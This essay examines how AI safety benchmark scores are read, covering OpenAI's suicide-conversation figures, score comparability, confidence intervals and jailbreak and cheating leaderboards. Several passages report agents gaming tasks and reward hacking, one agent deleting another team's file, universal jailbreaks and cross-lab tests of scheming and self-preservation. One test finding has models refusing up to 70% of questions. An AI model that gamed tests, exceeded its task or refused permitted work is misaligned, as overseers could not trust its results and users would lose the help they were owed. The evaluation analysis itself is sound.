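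Nearly all this evidence comes from people describing their own work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of how companies handle matters such as fairness and safety. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the studies, and only two studies included a controlled experiment. People may rely on numbers more or less than they tell an interviewer, so it would be useful to give engineers and policy staff the same score and watch what they decide.

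### A compass and a certificate

Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist who worked on both Hardy and colleagues' interviews and the two-view website, draws a distinction that helps explain these complaints. In an essay for Stanford AIMS Lab, he compares a benchmark to a compass when it helps people improve a model, and to a certificate when people take it as proof that the model is ready. A certificate needs more evidence because it has to be right about how good the model actually is, while a compass only has to point toward improvement.

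The distinction between formative and summative evaluation goes back to the philosopher Michael Scriven, who wrote about evaluating educational programmes in 1967. Formative evaluation takes place during development and helps people improve what they are making, while summative evaluation takes place at the end and judges whether it works. One of the engineers in Hardy and colleagues' study made a similar point when he compared a benchmark score to body weight. Weighing yourself every week is useful, he said, but you can't compare your weight with someone else's, because you may have different builds and health problems.

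Koyejo separates who acts on a score from how they read it. Either the builders or somebody outside the team may act, and either may read the score as a direction or as an absolute level. That gives four combinations:

| Who acts | Reads the score as a direction | Reads the score as a level |
|---|---|---|
| The team building the model | Formative use: is this version better than the last? | Internal gate: does this version pass our own limit? |
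| Someone outside the team | Ranking as verdict: it came first, so we can trust it | Summative use: is it safe enough to allow? |

The invented chatbot with an attack success rate of 1.25% can illustrate all four uses. If the previous version's rate was 2.5%, an engineer may conclude that the latest training helped, which is a formative use. The same company may use the score as an internal gate by refusing to release any version above 2%. A customer who buys the chatbot because its rate is lower than a competitor's is treating a ranking as a verdict, even though both products may be too dangerous for the customer's purpose. A regulator who asks whether 1.25% is acceptable is making a summative judgment and has to know what the 400 requests represent.

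Formative and summative evaluation differ in purpose, so they don't always fit these categories. An internal gate, for example, is a judgment about readiness even though the builders make it. Koyejo's main worry is that people move a score from one category to another without collecting the evidence that its new use requires. This made the safety scientist nervous because his colleagues had a score that was good for finding mistakes, and some of them wanted to rely on it to launch a product.

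The consequences of an error also fall on different people. An engineer who misreads a formative score may waste a round of training, and the company pays for it. If an unsafe model passes a summative test, its users suffer, though they had no part in the measurement. Koyejo adds that a product team can try a system before committing to it, whereas a regulator often has to decide beforehand from public evidence or step in after something has gone wrong. This slightly overstates the contrast, because a pilot with real customers also puts them at risk. But the product team can observe the pilot and stop it quickly, while a regulator may be unable to do either.

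### Rankings that survived a new test

The best-known evidence that a benchmark can guide research well but be a poor guarantee of performance comes from image recognition. For almost ten years, researchers had compared programs by how many of the same test photographs they labelled correctly from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Critics worried that the programs had become good at those photographs in particular. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a new test by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They collected photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded around the same time as the originals, and hired workers through the same online marketplace to check the labels. Then they tested a wide range of models on 10,000 of the new images.

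Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The model that had been in first place dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. On a more lenient measure, which gives a model five guesses, the best model lost about as much as the field had gained in five years. But the ranking hardly changed. The leader came third and the model in fourth place came first, while the models in 21st, 30th and 64th place stayed exactly where they were. A simple formula predicts the new accuracy, in per cent, from the old:

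new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that scored 80% on the old test would get 68.6% on the new one, and a model that scored 70% would get 57.5%. The old scores would have badly misled anyone who used them to judge how well each model performs, but not someone who only wanted to know which model was better.

To find out why accuracy fell, Recht and colleagues split the difference in error between the two tests into three parts:

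L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

L is a model's error rate, S and S′ are the old and new tests, and D and D′ are the much larger pools of possible images they were drawn from. The first bracket measures how far researchers had tuned the model to the old test, and the second measures whether the new pool is harder. The third is chance, which could account for only about one percentage point with 10,000 images.

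The remaining explanations were tuning and difficulty. The better and generally newer models lost slightly less accuracy, which is why the multiplier in the formula is above 1. Tuning should have made the newest models lose the most, because researchers had had the most time to adjust them to the old photographs. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were a little harder. When they built a test from only the easiest photographs they had collected, the models almost exactly matched their old accuracies. A slight change in how people select test items can evidently move a score by more than ten points.

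### Why safety rankings may be less stable

Recht and colleagues' new test used fresh photographs of the same kind as the old one, but people who attack chatbots look for whatever still works. A model that resists last year's jailbreaks best may therefore do worse than its rivals against new ones. Koyejo also warns that companies may train towards a benchmark to different degrees. If one laboratory trains its model on the types of attack in a public test and another doesn't, the first model can move up the ranking without becoming safer against other attacks.

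Labelling photographs is also a much narrower task than being safe. A program that gets better at recognising dogs will often get better at recognising cats, whereas a chatbot can get better at handling requests about weapons and worse at handling requests about self-harm. The ranking of two models can also reverse depending on which kind of error is measured, as it did for DeepSeek-R1-7B and Llama-3-8B in Al Hasan and Biswas's results. Which of two models ranks higher may therefore depend on which kinds of requests a benchmark includes and how much weight each gets.

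Chance matters more when failures are rare. On the new ImageNet test, even the best models made more than 2,700 mistakes in 10,000 photographs, so a real difference between two models had plenty of opportunities to appear. Suppose two chatbots have true failure rates of 1.25% and 2% on harmful requests. On a random set of 400 requests, they would fail 5 and 8 times on average, and roughly one time in six the worse chatbot would fail less often. The models that changed places at the top of the ImageNet ranking had also been less than half a point apart.

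A perfectly stable ranking would still resolve only some questions about safety, because one chatbot would come first even if all of them gave dangerous advice to people in crisis.

### One disclosure and its readers

The figures on suicide and self-harm that OpenAI published on 27 October 2025 let us compare how different groups use the same numbers. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The first figure is a share of users and the second is a share of messages, though both are easy to mistake for shares of conversations.

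OpenAI's post doesn't say how many people 0.15% is. Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, an article for the technology site TechCrunch, supplied the missing number, which was more than 800 million weekly users. The multiplication is simple:

0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week

OpenAI warns that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the estimate a good deal, and that it has to accept some false alarms from its detection system. Suppose 1,000 people in a million really show such signs. A system that finds 900 of them and wrongly flags only 0.06% of everyone else would flag about 1,500 people, or 0.15%, and about 600 of those would be false alarms. OpenAI doesn't say whether it corrected its estimate for false alarms.

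OpenAI also published several measures of how well the model responds, some in the post and others in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which came out the same day. Both documents describe an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model.

| What OpenAI measured | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with desired behaviour in over 1,000 difficult conversations, graded automatically | 91%, up from 77% | August version of GPT-5 |
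| Undesired answers, as judged by clinicians (630 responses) | 52% fewer | GPT-4o, an older model |
| Responses that fell short in actual use, estimated | 65% fewer | August version of GPT-5 |
| No disallowed content, self-harm intent test | 93.3%, up from 87.4% | August version of GPT-5 |
| No disallowed content, self-harm instructions test | 89.0%, up from 80.5% | August version of GPT-5 |

All five results show improvement, which is good evidence that the update helped. It is much harder to say how safe the new version is. The post scores compliance with "desired behaviors", and the addendum scores whether a reply avoids content that OpenAI's policies forbid. These sound like different standards, since a reply that contained nothing forbidden but failed to mention a crisis line might meet only the second. Yet both documents give what appear to be the same results for psychosis and mania,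 a rise from about 27% to about 92%. A reader therefore can't tell whether the remaining 8% of replies were dangerous or merely imperfect.

Many readers would probably most like to know how many people in crisis get a bad response each week, but they can't work this out from the published figures. Taking 9% of 1.2 million, which gives 108,000, isn't a sound estimate because the 9% comes from conversations that OpenAI chose because models were likely to fail on them. The company says its error rates don't represent average use. The estimate of 65% fewer bad responses does concern actual use, but OpenAI gives no starting rate. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%.

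### The company, the clinicians and the press

OpenAI used the tests mostly to find where its models could improve, and made them hard enough that the models would not yet score perfectly. It said that later measurements might not be directly comparable but remained useful for tracking "direction and progress". But the company opened its public announcement with a reduction of 65 to 80% in responses that fell short. Someone worried about a relative who uses ChatGPT would naturally take that figure as a measure of how safe the model was, though it showed only that the model had improved.

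The clinicians worked with individual replies instead of percentages. More than 170 of them helped OpenAI by writing model answers, giving advice or rating responses. Psychiatrists and psychologists rated over 1,800 responses across three subjects and agreed with each other 71 to 77% of the time about whether a response was desirable. If each had called half the responses desirable at random, they would have agreed 50% of the time, so by that baseline they achieved about 42 to 54% of the possible improvement over chance. That is respectable but leaves a lot of disagreement. A compliance score of 91% therefore doesn't mean that any particular psychiatrist would approve of 91% of the replies.

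Disagreement of this kind also occurs outside OpenAI. Li and colleagues interviewed a benchmark developer working on mental health, who said that clinical psychiatrists struggled to identify harm even within their own field. His team needed training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of marking before the experts agreed well enough. Some of the other developers thought that a benchmark should record such differences rather than try to remove them. That would be inconvenient for an engineer who needs one target for training, but a hospital choosing a chatbot might want to know which replies had divided the experts.

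The clinicians who graded OpenAI's tests belonged to a network that the company had built, though OpenAI describes them as independent. Their ratings are expert evidence about the replies they saw, not an outside assessment of the product.

Journalists turned the same figures into different stories. Zeff's headline was about people who "talk to ChatGPT about suicide", a broader group than the one OpenAI counted, because it would include a student who is writing an essay on suicide prevention and shows no sign of planning suicide. The subheading of *ChatGPT*, an article on the German technology site heise online, referred to "Millions of people". At a rate of 0.15%, even two million people would require more than 1.3 billion weekly users. Denver7, a local Colorado television station, reported that such conversations were rare and that problematic answers had fallen by 52%.

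"Rare" and "more than a million people" are both fair descriptions of 0.15% of 800 million. An engineer looking for examples among billions of messages has good reason to call these conversations rare, and someone planning crisis services has good reason to care about the million. A reader who sees only one of these descriptions can be misled. The 52% figure can also mislead, because it compares the new model with GPT-4o and so doesn't isolate what the October update changed.

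The meaning of the evaluation score changed more seriously. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reported the rise from 77 to 91% as substantial progress, which is a fair reading of the direction. Çelebi (2025) wrote, in the summary under the headline of *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*, that OpenAI was improving GPT-5's "crisis response accuracy to 91%". This wording turned a measure of compliance with company guidelines on unusually hard cases into a general level of accuracy in a crisis. In Koyejo's terms, a compass reading had become a certificate within a day. The word "accuracy" may make the model sound better than it is, by suggesting that its replies were clinically right, or worse, because people could think that it fails 9% of everyone in crisis.

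### What ordinary readers make of a score

These articles show what the public could have read, but not how people understood it. The workplace studies don't show that either. Ghosh and colleagues designed their summary view partly for non-technical readers but tested it with specialists, who liked it. One said it saved a huge amount of time, but that mainly benefits people who already read evaluation reports for work. Ghosh and colleagues plan further research with users.

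A fairly simple experiment could test how lay people interpret such a score. Researchers could tell one randomly chosen group that a chatbot gives compliant answers in 91% of conversations about suicide. They could give a second group the same figure and add that the company had picked conversations in which the chatbot was likely to fail, and show a third group a few of the failed replies as well. All three groups would then estimate how often the chatbot gives a harmful answer in ordinary use, and say whether they would let a troubled friend rely on it. If the first two groups gave the same estimates, OpenAI's warning about its figures would have very little effect on how the public interprets them.

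## When two safety scores can be compared

Comparing two companies' scores is harder than reading one company's, because different tests can have the same name. FORTRESS, a collection of dangerous requests about national security and public safety, has at least four versions. *FORTRESS* (2025), the paper that introduced it, describes 500 requests, but Scale AI, the data company behind the test, runs a leaderboard under the same name with more than 1,010. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, a study of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, used a subset of 180. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) announced a new safety index that includes another version, called FORTRESS-AA.

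### What can change under the same name

How testers make a harmful request can affect a safety score as much as what they request. In *Quantifying CBRN Risk*, ten commercial models gave harmful help 33.8% of the time when asked directly and 86.0% of the time under one type of jailbreak. MLCommons graded 39 systems on ordinary harmful requests and again on jailbreaks. With jailbreaks, 35 systems got a lower grade and four got the same grade. A company that tests only direct requests and a critic who tests only jailbreaks could therefore publish very different but accurate scores for the same model.

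Safety filters can change which model answers. When Claude Fable 5's safeguards block a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, may answer instead. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, this happened on about 8% of the tasks when Artificial Analysis measured how well Fable 5 does economically useful work. Artificial Analysis counted the older model's answers, so its score measures the two models together. Vals AI, another testing company, published one score that included those answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Customers whose blocked requests will go to the older model need the first score, while the second is more useful for studying Fable 5 alone.

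The new safety index from Artificial Analysis has a related problem. It tests commercial models through their makers' own services, but it runs open-weight models on its own computers without safety filters. This is a sensible way to simulate an attacker, who could download an open model and leave the filters off. But the ranking isn't a reliable forecast of what patients will see if a hospital runs an open model behind filters.

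The safety score of an AI agent, which carries out tasks by itself, can depend heavily on its instructions and surroundings. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested how often 22 models cheated on 23 cybersecurity tasks, for instance by searching the internet for a published solution. Strict instructions not to cheat reduced the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under some of the warnings. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, so a low cheating rate for an agent working alone is little guide to how a team will behave.

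Rates can also have different denominators. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs and mentions that the US standards agency NIST had earlier found it in 0.3% of the logs from the same benchmark. Agents succeeded 41.5% of the time, so successful runs with cheating made up about 15.4% of all runs (0.371 × 41.5%). The different denominators explain only a small part of the gap. The rest presumably comes from the choice of models, the test setup and how hard the auditors looked.

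Finally, there is the grader. As with OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, false alarms can make up much of a score when real cases are rare:

observed failure rate = true rate × share of failures caught + (1 − true rate) × share of safe replies wrongly flagged

Suppose two laboratories test the same model, which fails on 1% of requests. Each laboratory's grader catches 90% of the failures, but the first wrongly flags 0.2% of safe replies and the second wrongly flags 1%. The laboratories would then report failure rates of about 1.1% and 1.9%. Someone who saw only these scores would think the second laboratory had a much worse model, but more than half of the replies its grader flagged were safe.

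XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that tests for over-refusal, has more than one grading method. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest*, two people and the language model GPT-4 labeled replies on a four-level scale in the original evaluation. HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard, uses a separate grading procedure, so an "XSTest score" is ambiguous unless the grader is named.

### Five failures in 400

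Two scores can differ by chance even when the tests and graders are identical. The invented chatbot from earlier failed on 5 of 400 harmful requests, but another random sample of 400 might easily have produced 3 failures or 8. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible true failure rates. If testers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

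The statistician Edwin Wilson published a good formula for this in 1927:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, 5/400 or 0.0125, n is the number of requests, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The centre of the interval is 0.0171 and the margin is 0.0118, so the interval runs from about 0.5% to 2.9%. The formula in most introductory textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 0.2% to 2.3%, but it works badly when failures are rare. If a model has no failures in 400 requests, the formula gives a margin of zero, even though the model could still fail on other requests.

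More tests narrow the interval, but slowly. If the test had been four times as large and the chatbot had failed on 20 of 1,600 requests, its score would still be 1.25%, and the interval would run from about 0.8% to 1.9%. The policy officer who had promised a rate below 2% could then sign with some confidence. Testers may not be able to run that many requests, though. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some now get days instead of weeks to study a model before release, and that bigger tests are becoming too expensive.

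*AVISE* (2026) describes software for testing the security of AI systems. Its sample report includes a warning that one test had only 25 runs, fewer than the suggested 100. Even after passing all 100 runs, a model could still have a true failure rate of about 3%, compared with about 11% after passing all 25.

These calculations also treat the requests as independent. Suppose the 400 requests are really 20 ideas, each reworded 20 times. If the rewordings of an idea tend to succeed or fail together, the effective sample size is closer to 20 than to 400, and the real interval is much wider than 0.5% to 2.9%. The interval also doesn't account for grading mistakes or the possibility that the requests are unlike those of actual attackers.

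### From one attempt to a hundred

On Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a score of 1.4% for chemical weapons. This is the chance that its safeguards fail in a single attempt. An attacker can try again, and if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − 0.014)ᵏ

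This gives about 13% for 10 attempts, 51% for 50 and 76% for 100. Two laboratories could publish scores more than fifty times apart for the same model if one reported results per attempt and the other per hundred attempts. The comparison between models changes too. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scores 5.7% on the same test, about four times Astra's score, but its chance of failing at least once in 100 independent attempts would be 99.7%, only about 1.3 times Astra's.

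Independence means that the result of one attempt doesn't affect the chances of the next. It is an idealisation, and real attempts can depart from it in either direction. If a tenth of the requests each have a 14% chance of succeeding and the rest have no chance, the average is still 1.4% per attempt. But an attacker who picks one request at random and repeats it 100 times will succeed only about 10% of the time, because nine requests in ten will never work. Whenever requests differ in this way, repeating one succeeds less often than the formula predicts. An attacker who tries 100 different requests and needs only one to succeed has a chance closer to 76%.

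Success rates vary between people as well as between requests. In one set of competition results on Gray Swan's site, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, an average of more than 1,200 each, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. If everyone had tried equally often, with the same independent chance each time, almost everyone would have succeeded at least once, but only 1,179 people did. The successes were far from evenly spread, though the figures don't measure skill exactly, because many of those who never succeeded probably gave up early.

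Attackers also learn from failure, which makes later attempts more likely to work, but a company may notice a user who keeps asking about weapons and close the account. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, instead measures resistance by how long experts take to break a model. Every leading system eventually failed, but the time needed for the best-defended models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in about six months. This measure accounts for learning, which a failure rate per attempt can't, though it depends on who the experts are.

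### Perspective API and a grader that kept changing

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, released Perspective API in 2017 to help newspapers and websites moderate readers' comments. A website sends it a comment and gets back a number from 0 to 1, which estimates how likely a reader is to find the comment toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. A newspaper might hold every comment that scores above 0.8 for a moderator to check.

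Researchers also used Perspective to test language models. For *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), Gehman and colleagues gave models about 100,000 sentence openings from the web and had Perspective score the continuations. They generated 25 continuations of each opening and recorded the worst score, so their measure also depended on the number of attempts. Later researchers who wanted to show that a new method reduced toxicity could compare their results with the scores in earlier papers.

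Jigsaw kept retraining Perspective, its toxicity scorer, to correct weaknesses and biases. This helped moderators, who had to judge new comments and had little reason to care whether old ones would now score differently. Researchers, however, needed the scorer to stay the same. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, used a newer version of Perspective to rescore the models on HELM, Stanford's general collection of language model tests. The ranking changed even though the models had not. Pozzobon and colleagues concluded that researchers who reused older scores may have been wrong about which models and methods were better.

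Content moderators and researchers both used Perspective, and updates that improved it for moderation made new toxicity scores hard to compare with those in older papers. Researchers could not reasonably expect Jigsaw to stop fixing the tool, but they could keep the models' outputs and score them all again with one version. Those who had kept only the average toxicity score couldn't do this. The same risk exists today when the grader is a commercial language model, which its maker may update or withdraw.

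### Two laboratories test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more direct comparison by running their own safety tests on each other's models. Each published its results on 27 August under the title *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards for the other, so the results reflect the models more than the products customers were using.

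The companies' tests only partly overlapped. OpenAI looked at whether models put the right instructions first when instructions conflict, whether they resist jailbreaks, whether they make up facts, and whether they scheme, meaning secretly pursue goals of their own. Anthropic looked at flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, cooperation with human misuse, and the ability to undermine safety tests and oversight. A model could therefore do well on one company's tests and badly on the other's without the results contradicting each other.

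How the models rank on the test of made-up facts depends on how safety is defined. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, and so made relatively few false statements. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made more false statements. Claude did better if safety means only avoiding false statements, but the result is much less clear if refusing to answer a harmless question also counts as a failure. OpenAI reported both refusals and errors, so readers can apply their own definition.

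Even for misuse, which both companies tested, the tests measured different things. OpenAI ran a set of jailbreaks, and Claude did less well than o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic had an AI system hold long simulated conversations with each model, and found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with harmful projects than its own models or o3. These results are compatible, and o3 did well in both, which is better evidence than either company could have produced alone.

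The findings came with a warning against exact comparisons, partly because each laboratory knew its own models far better than the other's. A team that has spent months adjusting a test to its own model may misjudge an unfamiliar model. The exercise still improved on comparing two system cards, because in each half one team applied the same tests and grading policy to both companies' models.

### From 12 shared tests to several scoreboards

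Laboratories have not always reported results on the same safety tests. In their survey, Röttger and colleagues found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, but only 12 that anyone was using to evaluate the most advanced models as of March 2024. In *HELM Safety* (2024), Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues looked at 24 prominent models and five well-known safety tests, or 120 possible results. Developers or the tests' creators had reported full results for 17 of the 120, and another 9 were for outdated versions of the models. Thirteen models had no results. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo could be compared on only one of the five tests, XSTest.

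Kaiyom and colleagues ran all five tests on all 24 models themselves to fill in the table. Missing results are a much smaller problem in 2026 than they were in 2024. Stanford AIMS Lab now lists XSTest results for 81 models from the HELM Safety leaderboard, the Artificial Analysis index covers 56 models, and Gray Swan has published reports on 78.

This progress has come largely from outsiders. Most public data on model safety still comes from the developers' own tests, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news article about Gray Swan's results. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an announcement from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, criticizes laboratories for describing their safeguards in their own terms and usually comparing a model only with its predecessor. For example, every improvement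 OpenAI reported in its October 2025 figures on suicide and self-harm was over an earlier OpenAI model.

### Dollars, attempts and runs

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports how much it would cost to defeat a model's safeguards. It counts only "universal" jailbreaks, which work on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. In July 2026 the team tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks on each of four models, then estimated how much an attacker with the same tools would have to spend to find a universal one.

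FAR.AI found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that if one exists for either model, an attacker would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find it this way. Wilson's formula gives a range of about 5.0 to 8.0% for the success rate on Grok and 1.1 to 2.8% on Gemini, so the difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance.

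Expertise made a much bigger difference than chance. When experts assembled 500 jailbreaks from the same components, 385 were universal for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but still none for the other two models. Timm and colleagues also say that estimating the cost in other ways changes the dollar figures but not the models' order. Like the ImageNet accuracies that Recht and colleagues studied, the costs seem more reliable as a ranking than as absolute amounts.

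Under the 75% cut-off, a jailbreak that works on 76% of requests in a single area counts, but one that works on 74% in all five areas doesn't. A model with many jailbreaks of the second kind would look perfectly secure from the dollar figure alone, so it helps that Timm and colleagues also report average attack success rates.

FAR.AI's $58 figure for attacking Grok 4.5 has different meanings in its announcement and its technical report. The announcement slightly overstates the result by saying that $58 was enough for an attack that worked "across every domain we tested". In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that works in at least one area, and jailbreaks found by random search tended to work in only one.

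Gray Swan launched its tracker on 1 December 2026, the same day as the Artificial Analysis index. Its tests of chemical and biological misuse cover 54 models and measure how likely a model is to fail within one attempt. Gray Swan collects jailbreaks through public competitions with cash prizes and keeps its test items private. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 2.3% and 3.3%, and Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% and 6.2%.

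These percentages can't be converted straightforwardly into FAR.AI's dollar figures. Gray Swan counts a single break, even if the same approach never works again, whereas FAR.AI counts only attacks that an attacker can reuse. A model with many isolated weaknesses could do badly on Gray Swan's measure and well on FAR.AI's.

A third Gray Swan test instead measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%.

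Because the cheating score is an average over 25 scenarios, a single scenario can contribute up to four percentage points. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 4.1% could come from occasional cheating in many scenarios or almost entirely from constant cheating in one.

### Whether the rankings agree

The table compares the four models in FAR.AI's July tests with a newer model from each of the same companies.

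| Company | Cost of a universal jailbreak (Timm and colleagues) | Runs with cheating (Gray Swan) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: over $14,000 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5: over $14,000 | Claude Fable 5.2: 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro: $278 | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0% |
| xAI | Grok 4.5: $58 | Grok 4.7: 50.9% |

The companies come in the same order in both columns, with OpenAI and Anthropic ahead of Google and xAI last. But if the cheating scores ordered the four companies at random, they would match FAR.AI's ranking this well one time in twelve, because FAR.AI has a tie for first place. The order by cheating score also depends on which model represents Google. The comparison uses Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which cheated in 18.6% of runs. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated in 62.8%, Google would fall below xAI.

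Other jailbreak tests give some support to the top half of the order. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, a LessWrong post, reports that only the Claude and GPT families stayed above 80 throughout on StrongREJECT, where a higher score means stronger safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of models, on areas such as governance and risk assessment. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* gives Anthropic's grade as 2.66 out of 4 and xAI's as 0.65. These grades are consistent with that order, but a well-run company can still release a model with weak safeguards.

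The agreement mostly disappears for individual models that have been through different kinds of test.

| Model | Resisting misuse | Cheating on tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% chance of failure per attempt, chemical weapons (Gray Swan) | Lowest rate, 0.8% (Gray Swan) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No universal jailbreak found (Timm and colleagues) | Highest rate of any public model that METR had tested |
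| Grok 4.7 | Third place (F5) | Second-highest rate, 50.9% (InternetUA) |

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* rank Grok 4.7 third. F5, a network security company, bases them on how easily common attacks manipulate a model. Neither case is a contradiction, because refusing to help with a weapon and doing honest work are different properties. A customer who wants an agent to manage shared files should care much more about honest work.

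Disagreements between scoreboards that supposedly measure the same thing are harder to explain. F5 ranks Claude Haiku 5.5 second for resisting attacks, but *LLM Security Rankings*, from another security company, 0DIN, lists Anthropic's Haiku family as the third most jailbroken of the previous six months. 0DIN combines several versions into one family, so older Haiku models may explain the difference. Its list also seems unstable. Another edition, based on 43 scans of 22 models, or about two per model, has two Meta models at the top and no Anthropic model among the first five.

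F5 tested Grok 4.7 and FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5, which may explain why Grok did surprisingly well on F5's list compared with FAR.AI's test. Safeguards can change a lot between versions. Timm and colleagues' experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 but none in Grok 4.5, though Grok 4.5 did no better than 4.3 in the other four areas. xAI may have improved the safeguards again, or F5's attacks may be easier to resist. Finding out would require running both tests on the same version.

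The Artificial Analysis index, which combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, is only partly independent of other people's benchmarks. Three of its five parts are adapted versions of FORTRESS, OR-Bench and CyberSecEval. Scale AI and Gray Swan also supported the list of risks that Artificial Analysis published with the index. If the index's ranking agreed with the FORTRESS leaderboard, the shared questions would explain some of the agreement.

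Even if all rankings agreed, they would not show how safe the best models are. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in the spring of 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), all four produced a feasible plan for a serious attack in under 12 hours. A few months later, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the Claude and GPT models it tested, but it says that this result "is not a certificate of safety". The GAO needed only one harmful plan from each product, while FAR.AI sought a method that would work on most requests, and the model versions may also have differed.

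## Combining different harms into one number

A chatbot that explains how to grow a dangerous virus and one that encourages a teenager to stop eating have failed in very different ways. Anyone who combines these failures into one score has to decide how many of one kind are as bad as one of the other. Sociologists call this commensuration, which *Commensuration as a Social Process* (Espeland and Stevens, 1998) defines as comparing different things on a common scale. An everyday example is money, since prices let a shopper compare a haircut with a bag of oranges.

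Commensuration turns differences of kind into differences of amount. This saves a lot of thought, but Espeland and Stevens also analyse it as a form of power, because whoever designs the scale decides which differences matter. People sometimes refuse to take part, as the Yavapai did in the 1970s when a proposed dam in Arizona threatened to flood most of their reservation at Fort McDowell. Planners tried to weigh the loss of the land against gains in water supply and flood control, and the Yavapai answered that the land was not for sale at any price.

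Some people would say that no amount of helpfulness could make up for certain AI failures, such as producing sexual material about children. A weighted average can't express this view, because however heavily it counts such failures, an improvement elsewhere can still offset a small increase in them. The designer would have to add a separate rule, for example that any such failure disqualifies the model.

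### Why strangers ask for numbers

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that people accept numbers in place of expert judgement mostly when they are far apart or don't trust each other. They can't rely on reputation, as long-time colleagues can, so they want a rule that gives the same result whoever applies it.

Porter argues that experts adopt rigid calculations when outsiders are strong enough to challenge them. One of his main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and canals. During the twentieth century it developed increasingly strict rules for comparing costs and benefits, largely because railways, electricity companies and rival government agencies kept attacking its projects. British actuaries in the 1850s were much more secure, because they belonged to a small, respected profession. They told a parliamentary committee that no formula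 could replace their judgement about whether an insurance company was sound.

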